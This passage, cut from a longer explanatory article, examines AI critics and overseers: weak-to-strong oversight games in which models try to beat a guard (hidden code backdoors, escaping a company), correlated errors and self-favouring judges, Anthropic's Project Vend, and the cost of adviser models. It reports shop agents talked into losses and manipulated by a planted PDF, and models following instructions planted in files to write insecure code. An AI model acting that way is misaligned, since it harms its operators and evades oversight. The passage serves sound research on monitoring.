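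The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but choosing by critique worked better when the models added six-digit numbers or answered reading-comprehension questions. The critiques were useful even on summaries, where people who saw them found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately planted, compared with 27% for people who didn't.

These were models from 2022 that criticised their own work, so the critic was always as capable as the author. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to get past it. They had pairs of models play four games. One model, the "Guard", acted as overseer, and the other, the "Houdini", tried to defeat it. The team then gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess:

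chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. For general capability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points in general capability doesn't have to produce the same gap in a game, because skill at overseeing may rise faster or more slowly with capability than skill at escaping does. The team fitted lines to these relationships and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point general gap:

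| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% that guessing would give. The estimates are also for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check must succeed, and the estimates assume the number of steps that gives the best odds of success.

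These numbers are alarming but rely on a lot of extrapolation. In the Backdoor Code games that the team ran, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, and Guards could spot a strong model's working backdoor as easily as a weak model's. The Houdinis were also told to deceive, so the games are a better guide to sabotage than to honest mistakes.

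How capable a critic needs to be also depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, both as solvers and as checkers of one another's solutions. Checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished one by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. But a checker that doesn't know the relevant chemistry can do little to check an answer about chemistry. Spotting a skipped step may also take less knowledge than finding the answer, which would explain how Caddie's small critic could help much larger agents.

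### When models make the same mistakes

A critic as capable as the agent is of little use if it fails on the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options.

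Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed on more wrong answers. Accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same error when the key is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges scored models less accurate than themselves too high, because they accepted every wrong answer they shared with those models. They scored more accurate models too low, because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers wrong. A critic that solves a problem itself and compares results would make both kinds of error.

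Raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar two models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

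The observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the results. These values are then averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for the correct option plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for the wrong ones, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

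Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results. If a developer upgrades both the agent and the critic, the agent should make fewer mistakes, but the critic may miss a larger share of them.

For two critics reviewing the same work, the cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each misses a share m of the bad actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

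share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two critics each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1², or 1%, of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.25%. Out of 1,000 bad actions, one critic alone would miss 100. Adding the second still helps, but it reduces the misses to about 32, rather than the 10 expected under independence.

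Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured such correlations in 15 open models from five families. The models judged whether statements were true, and the team counted how often two models accepted the same false one. They got each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes". The other was a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a verdict from the model's internal activity. The comparison of model families used two kinds of probe:

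| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False statements both accept, same family | False statements both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but the share of false statements that got past both models hardly changed. Two of the families each contained a single, rather inaccurate model, which could have hidden a benefit. Without those families, the benefit was still at most about one percentage point.

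The formula explains why. The m² term doesn't depend on the correlation at all, and in this study it accounted for about half of the shared errors. If both critics miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. But the critic from the other family may not be as accurate. When two critics have different miss rates, a and b, the formula becomes

share that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

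If the critic from the other family misses 15% instead of 10%, the joint miss rate is 4.3%, and the benefit of the lower correlation is gone.

The results don't suggest that probes offer a more independent check than the models' answers, even though two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. With both methods set to accept equally many statements, two models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time according to their answers and 9.1% according to mass-mean probes. But the errors were no less correlated with probes (0.28) than with answers (0.25). The improvement came almost entirely from the probes being more accurate, and they had the advantage of training on statements labelled true or false.

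Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It can't catch errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

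Adding more critics runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

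The average correlation between judges on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

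Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these wrong answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Bugs in code are usually less open to interpretation, but the result still adds to the doubt about voting in systems such as Anthropic's code review.

### When a critic favours work like its own

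A model is especially lenient when it reviews work in the same conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and computer actions, either in the conversation where the model had produced them or in a fresh one. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its working code from its faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. Its ratings of faulty code rose more than its ratings of working code.

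In another test, models followed instructions planted in the files and wrote insecure code. They were up to five times as likely to approve this code when they reviewed it in the original conversation. Letting one model reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Where the work appears in the conversation matters far more than whether it is labeled as the model's own, much as in Tsui's experiments on self-correction. A developer can avoid most of this bias by running the critic in a fresh context, even if the critic is the same model as the agent. Developers who keep the review in the agent's conversation may not notice the bias, because standard tests often use code from another source. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 did equally well in every format when it rated GPT-5's code.

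A critic given a fresh context may still prefer familiar work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them on CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The relationship was weaker but still present for every judge after the team controlled for the answering model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

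Shared blind spots could produce this pattern, even though it looks like favouritism. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, whoever wrote it. CAPA measures how much models' mistakes overlap.

A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which can look like bias. Researchers have tried several ways to control for this. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. If the other models rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places.

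Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different comparison to test whether judges favour their own answers. On questions a judge had answered wrongly, they measured how readily it voted for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for that answer just as readily, it was bad at judging the question rather than favouring itself.

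On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance of being the better choice, and gave other models' wrong answers nearly the same. Qwen2.5-72B favoured itself, giving its own wrong answers 62.0% and the others about 43%. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. Most of the apparent favouritism was therefore a lack of ability. A real preference remained in about half of the tests, and the Qwen models showed it most consistently.

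*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own work. For the same answers, each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, mostly tracked the quality of the answers, so it made the strongest family, Qwen, look very biased and the weakest, Yi, not biased at all.

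Familiarity may be part of the reason. On average, each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. However, these judges were not very reliable, and they changed their choice more than half the time when the team swapped the order of the two answers.

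The evidence that judges favour their own choices is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges appeared at first to do so. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent preference, but nearly every other judge also rated its choices highly. No significant self-preference remained after controls for quality and for differences between judges. Favouritism seems to vary between models, and it is probably a smaller cause of missed mistakes than weak judgment or shared errors. Most of these studies also had judges compare two answers or rate one, and a slight preference for one answer may not stop a critic from reporting an obvious bug.

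### Does a critic from another developer help?

A common remedy is to use a critic from another developer. The strongest evidence for it comes from the tests by Lu and colleagues. They measured how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until the checker accepted a solution:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the checker shares the solver's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

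Models gained the least from checking their own solutions, more from using a checker in the same family, and the most from using one in a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from older models.

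Critics from a different model family than the solver may seem better partly because of how they are compared. A strong model checking its own work has few mistakes to catch, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker and have more room to improve. A fairer comparison would give the same solver's work to equally accurate critics from its own family and from other families.

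The tests by Lu and colleagues also differ from those by Gorbett and colleagues, who had both models judge statements from existing datasets and found almost no benefit from a change of model family. Lu and colleagues had one model check another's mistakes, which a related model is especially likely to find convincing. Gorbett and colleagues themselves expect errors to correlate more in that situation. A critic reviewing an agent also checks another model's mistakes, so a change of family may help it more than the results on fixed statements suggest. Neither study tested critics on long agent tasks.

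Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

In the programmer paddo's log, another company's model often found serious bugs after Claude had reviewed the code. This is encouraging, but it is only an anecdote, and a second review by Claude might have caught some of those bugs too. To isolate the effect of using a different company's model, both models would have to give the same code a second review.

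A critic from another developer is therefore worth trying, but variety doesn't justify accepting a much less accurate one. Developers can test the options by planting known faults in realistic tasks and counting how many get past both the agent's own checks and each candidate critic. It would take several thousand faults to tell a joint miss rate of 4.2% from one of 3.3%, but a few hundred would reveal larger differences, which are common. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair.

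Better evidence can also help where switching to a critic from another developer does not. Two models from different companies may both misread the same fare rule. If the critic can query the booking system and gets back "refund due: $0", it has much less to misread.

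## How do mistakes spread from one model to the next?

In a pipeline of several models, one model's mistake becomes part of the next model's input. For example, an agent acts on a faulty summary, a critic judges the action against the same summary, and a supervisor approves it because the agent's report sounds reasonable. Each extra model may catch the mistake, repeat it, or add a new one.

### A supervisor for an AI shopkeeper

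In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling things below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius a supervisor, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash.

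The CEO set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared chat channel. In one message, the CEO announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. The CEO was therefore both an adviser and a permission checker. A third agent designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts.

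After the CEO was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But the CEO granted about eight of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have granted 800 or more. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop gave up revenue in other ways. The shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the CEO.

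According to Anthropic, the CEO agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. The company suspects that training models to be helpful led both agents to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastic, and the CEO agent drafted terms for 400 pounds. The CEO agent cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

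The two agents also reinforced each other's behaviour. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night, exchanging ever more ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". In the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality*, the founders of Andon Labs discuss how groups of agents can also drift back into acting like helpful assistants, whatever their assigned roles.

A supervisor that relies on an agent's reports can also pick up false information that the agent has accepted. When *The Wall Street Journal* tested the shop in its newsroom, Claudius accepted a PDF as proof that its business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the paper's staff, and it agreed to replace the CEO agent with a journalist, as Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* recounts. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock.

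Procedures helped more than pressure from the CEO. Before quoting a price and delivery time for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. The new procedure showed the agent the cost before it set a price, which a target such as "no sales at a loss" doesn't do.

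This was one shop, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same period. Employees also grew tired of haggling, so the effect of the CEO or the procedures alone is unknown. The models are also out of date, and Andon Labs has since concluded that running vending machines is too easy for newer ones. It has given an AI agent a retail shop to run.

### A simple model of 50 steps

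Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, and a single uncorrected error makes the run fail. Without a critic, 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰) have no errors. If a critic catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.4% per step, and 82% of runs (0.996⁵⁰) finish without one.

Now add a summariser that rewrites the history after every step. Each time, it has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the critic can't see, because the critic reads the same summary. The share of clean runs falls to (0.996 × 0.99)⁵⁰, or about 50%. The table shows what different improvements would achieve:

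| Setup | Clean runs |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 36% |
| Agent and critic | 82% |
| Agent, critic and summariser | 50% |
| Same, but the critic repairs every error it can see | 61% |
| Same, but the summariser makes half as many errors | 64% |
| Same, but the critic can also repair 80% of the summariser's errors | 74% |

With the summariser in place, halving its error rate helps more than adding a critic that repairs every visible error. If the summariser introduced errors at about 1.6% of steps, it would cancel the critic's benefit. Bad advice from the critic has a similar effect. Even without a summariser, a critic that repairs 80% of errors but spoils 1% of good steps also leaves about 50% of runs clean.

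Real harnesses summarise much less often. With five summaries in 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of an unseen error, 78% of runs would be clean. But each summary then condenses many steps, so 1% is probably too low. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, the first summary alone lost about one of three rules on average. If each summary had a 10% chance of introducing an error, 48% of runs would be clean.

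All these figures assume that errors are independent, with the same chance of an error at every step and the same chance that the critic catches each one. In practice, errors cluster in hard tasks. If half of the tasks had a 4% error rate per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but without a critic, 56% of the agent's runs would have no errors, instead of 36%.

Correlated misses make the model overestimate how much the critic helps. A critic might catch 80% of planted faults but only half of the errors this agent makes, because the critic and the agent share blind spots. Then 61% of runs with the critic would be clean, instead of 82%. Context poisoning makes the overestimate worse, because a critic that missed an error once no longer has an 80% chance of catching it at the next step.

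The model is also too pessimistic because many errors aren't fatal. In Duan and colleagues' study of computer-using agents, the agents fixed just over half of their errors without help. The percentages are therefore better for comparing the effects of different changes than for predicting how often a real agent will succeed.

### Google's comparison of agent teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT measured how errors spread under different arrangements of agents. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks included web research, financial analysis, software engineering and crafting items in Minecraft. Each arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

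In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a model that divides the task and cross-checks the results before combining them. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success rate |
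|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent team | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised team | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The researchers estimated the amplification factors from the tokens in each run's record. The factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often a team fails than a single agent. Independent teams have a factor of 17, but they failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' 53.4%. For the other teams, the average success rates imply a failure ratio close to 1.

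*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent if the agents work on separate parts of a task, their errors are independent, and any surviving error spoils the result. A hub that catches errors lowers this limit. The paper also cites Google's figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but the largest team in the Google study had nine agents, which would make the limit nine, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

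Checking was associated with fewer errors of two kinds. The rate of failing to use information established earlier was 24.1% in independent teams (within the range for single agents), 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Teams with an orchestrator or debate also made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where structured numbers are easier to check.

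More communication didn't always help. In hybrid teams, agents passed rounding errors to one another, and numerical errors rose to 26.4%, compared with 18.3% in centralised teams. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, also rose, from 1.8% to 12.4%.

Containing errors did not reliably help teams complete more tasks. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1% but lowered it in Minecraft crafting from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one crafting task, a single agent needed only to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

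Kim and colleagues analyzed all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and found that error amplification did not significantly predict success after they controlled for other factors. This is a weak test, because they gave each arrangement the same amplification factor on every benchmark. With only five different values, the analysis can hardly separate error amplification from the other differences between arrangements. The orchestrator divides the work as well as checking it, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of checking.

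### What goes wrong with verification

A second line of research examines the causes of failed runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts helped develop its 14 failure modes, and a model then used them to label 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Of the failures, 44.2% concerned the design of the system and the instructions to its agents. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for instance when one withheld information or ignored what another had reported.

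The remaining 23.5% were verification failures. Agents stopped before the work was complete (6.2%), checked it partly or not at all (8.2%), or checked it and reached the wrong conclusion (9.1%). These are shares of all labelled failures, not of all runs. They may understate how much verification matters, because when a mistake starts with a vague instruction and spoils the final result, all later checks have also failed to catch it.

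Many of the verifiers checked only superficial properties. One team of agents wrote a chess program, and its verifier confirmed that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal of the task, the success rate of one system rose by 15.6 percentage points. The agents could evidently produce better programs, but no step in the original process compared the program with what the user wanted.

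In 2026 several studies applied MAST to other systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of failed investigations and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failed investigations and 50% of successful ones for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent that approves its own wrong answer has verified it incorrectly. Many GPT-OSS-120B runs also succeeded despite a bad check.

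*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting. In one, a chain of agents produced a confident probability, but the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are individual cases, but they show that a mistake can spread both when agents accept each other's work without checking it and when they criticise it.

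Agents that each hold private information have more trouble checking one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies a failure in which an agent relies on another's confirmation without checking it. Suppose a booking agent asks a billing agent whether a ticket is refundable, and the billing agent answers yes based on the booking agent's own notes. The claim then seems to have two sources but has only one. The paper's taxonomy also includes "detection without consequence", in which an agent detects a problem but nothing changes, as can happen when the acting agent ignores an adviser.

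Sometimes the critic is the source of the mistake. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports on a system of agents that searched for proofs of open mathematical problems. A proof needed approval from every critic, and the software counted a technical error during checking as a rejection. If five critics each had a 5% chance of a technical error, the system would reject 23% of correct proofs even if the critics judged the mathematics perfectly.

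The system also stored its critiques as memory for later attempts, so errors in the critiques carried over into new work. Reflexion (Shinn et al.) stores lessons too, but it has a signal of whether the attempt succeeded. An open problem provides no such signal, so a false criticism can stay in memory and steer later agents away from a correct approach.

### What limits the spread

Giving each model direct access to the evidence prevents some mistakes from spreading. In the 50-step model, if the critic could also repair 80% of the summariser's errors by comparing each summary with the original record, the share of clean runs would rise from 50% to 74%.

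Recording where each claim came from also helps. According to the model in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error starts to grow when agents pass it on faster than they correct it, and more connections between agents make this easier. In the paper's tests, tracking the origin of claims kept errors out of the final result in most runs. With such a record, the harness could detect that the billing agent's confirmation came from the booking agent's notes and that neither agent had consulted the airline.

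Ordinary code can do some of the checking when one agent hands work to another. *Maat* (2026) describes software that confirms that required fields are present, that names and other details match across handoffs, and that agents stay within their assigned roles. It can also stop a run that is going badly. The paper maps these checks to MAST's failure modes, but the mapping is conceptual and doesn't measure how many failures the software prevents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* goes further by giving code control over verification, the record of progress and the decision to stop, while the model reasons about causes. Code doesn't miss errors for the same reasons a language model does, but it can check only what a developer has specified.

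Developers may not need equally strong checks at every handoff. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents amplify, weaken or correct faulty input. They combined these measurements to predict how vulnerable a whole system would be. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the outcome directly. The team also used the measurements to choose where to intervene. The tests covered six kinds of workflow on knowledge and reasoning questions, all with Qwen models, so the method's accuracy on long tasks with tools is unknown.

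Checks at each handoff can't replace a check on the final result. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, a system can fail through interactions between its parts even when each part works as designed. In the flight example, buying the new seat and refusing to cancel the old ticket could each pass a separate check but together leave the traveller with two tickets. A final check of the traveller's bookings and charges would reveal the problem, ideally while the airline still allowed free cancellation.

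## What does a critic cost, and when does it pay for itself?

Each time a critic reviews an agent's work, it has to reread the task's history and write its analysis and advice, often while the agent waits. Some interventions interrupt good work, and the agent then needs extra steps to get back on course. Developers who train their own critic also have to recover the cost of training. In return, a critic can save steps, turn failures into successes or prevent damage.

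A critic's reading often costs far more than its writing. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At these prices, a critic that reads a 200,000-token history and writes 1,600 tokens costs $1.60 for the reading and about 6 cents for the writing. Caching, which stores text that a model has already processed, can cut the price of reading it again to $0.20 per million tokens. But a critic can't use the agent's cache if it runs on a different model.

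Frequent reviews quickly become expensive if the critic rereads the agent's growing history each time. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens. A critic that reads the whole history after every step reads 5.1 million tokens, which would cost about $41 without caching. Reading it only after steps 5, 25 and 50 would cost about $2.60.

### When reviews pay for themselves

In a simpler invented example, an agent takes 50 steps that use 1 unit each, and a full review uses 1.5 units on average. Reviewing every step adds 75 units, so the reviews would have to save 75 steps to break even, but the task has only 50. Three reviews add 4.5 units, so they save more than they use if they spare the agent five steps, for instance by stopping it from following a false lead.

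A critic can also pay for itself by making success more likely. If a developer reruns failed tasks until they succeed, the cost that matters is

cost per completed task = cost per run / success rate

If a run costs 50 units and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, each completed task costs 50 / 0.6, or about 83 units. With three reviews, a run costs 54.5 units, so if the reviews save no steps, the success rate has to reach about 65.4% to break even. With a review of every step, a run costs 125 units, so each completed task costs more than the original 83 units even if every run succeeds.

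False alarms mean a critic must help more to be worth using. Suppose one review in 20 disrupts a run that was going well and adds 10 steps. That adds an average of 0.5 units per review, bringing the total to 6 units for three reviews and 100 for 50.

Reviewing every step can still be worthwhile if failures do lasting damage. If deleting a customer database does 2,000 units of damage, spending 100 units per task on reviews is worthwhile once they prevent such a failure in more than 5% of tasks. It can therefore be worth having a permission checker examine many routine actions, while an adviser that mainly saves effort should run only a few times.

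### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026 Anthropic launched a tool that lets a cheaper model do the work and get guidance from a stronger one. At launch, the agent was Sonnet or the smaller Haiku, and the adviser was the more capable Opus (Anthropic, *The advisor strategy*, 2026). The agent decides when to call the tool. Anthropic's server then sends the adviser the whole conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, so the agent doesn't write a question. The adviser has no tools of its own and returns a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop. The agent then carries on.

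According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 including the adviser's reasoning. The agent pauses until the advice arrives.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Adding a model can lower the total cost because good advice saves tool calls and shortens the conversation, which the agent rereads at every step. If Sonnet alone costs $1.00 on a task and the advice costs $0.15, Sonnet's own cost has to fall to about $0.73 for the total to be 11.9% lower.

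Some of the reported saving may have come from turning off extended reasoning, which Sonnet could use when it worked alone but not when it had the adviser. The test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, is a fairer comparison because extended reasoning was off in both runs. Anthropic reports that the adviser raised the score and lowered the cost there too.

For Haiku, the adviser improved results but raised the cost. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. The pair cost 85% less than Sonnet alone but scored much lower. According to the current documentation, too, adding Opus to Sonnet should keep the total cost similar or lower it, while adding Opus to Haiku will raise it.

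The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports newer figures from the company. On SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 adviser reached about 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost, calling the adviser about once per task. This is a good result for someone who would otherwise run Fable 5 throughout. The article gives no score or cost for Sonnet 5 alone, so someone who already uses Sonnet 5 can't tell from these figures whether the adviser is worth adding.

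### When the adviser doesn't pay

On a short task, an adviser may have little to save. In *Claude Code's Hidden Advisor Tool*, Schmalbach asked Sonnet to explain how part of a software project worked. Sonnet alone cost $0.44. With an Opus adviser, Sonnet's share fell to $0.35, but the advice cost $0.33, for a total of about $0.69. Opus read 61,741 tokens to write 1,039, so reading made up more than 90% of its cost. The advice made the answer more precise, but Sonnet's first answer was already sound.

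In Claude Code, the adviser rereads the full transcript at every call, without caching, and Anthropic offers no setting to cap the number of calls. Developers who build their own agents can turn on caching, which starts to save money at about three calls per conversation, and can limit the adviser's output. In a small test on hard reasoning problems, a limit of 2,048 tokens reduced the average output about sevenfold with no detectable loss of quality.

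A developer should also compare the adviser with other ways of spending the same money. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, tested several setups on ten invented car-insurance claims, running each setup twice. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and how many tools it uses:

| Setup | Correct claims out of 10 (two runs) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 | $0.02 |
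| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 adviser | 9 and 7 | $0.10 to $0.13 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, alone | 9 and 8 | $0.05 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 adviser | 8 and 8 | $0.05 to $0.08 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort, alone | 10 and 10 | $0.05 |

The adviser helped Haiku, but Sonnet at medium effort did better for about half the price or less. Ten claims are too few to rank setups that score within a claim or two of each other, but the pattern of mistakes is more informative. The agents got the claim right whenever they consulted Opus, and their errors were on borderline claims that they decided without asking.

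### Three ways to spend less

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, compared different rules for when to call an adviser. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash and the adviser was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows some of their results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench:

| Arrangement | Coding success | Coding cost | Service success | Service cost |
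|---|---|---|---|---|
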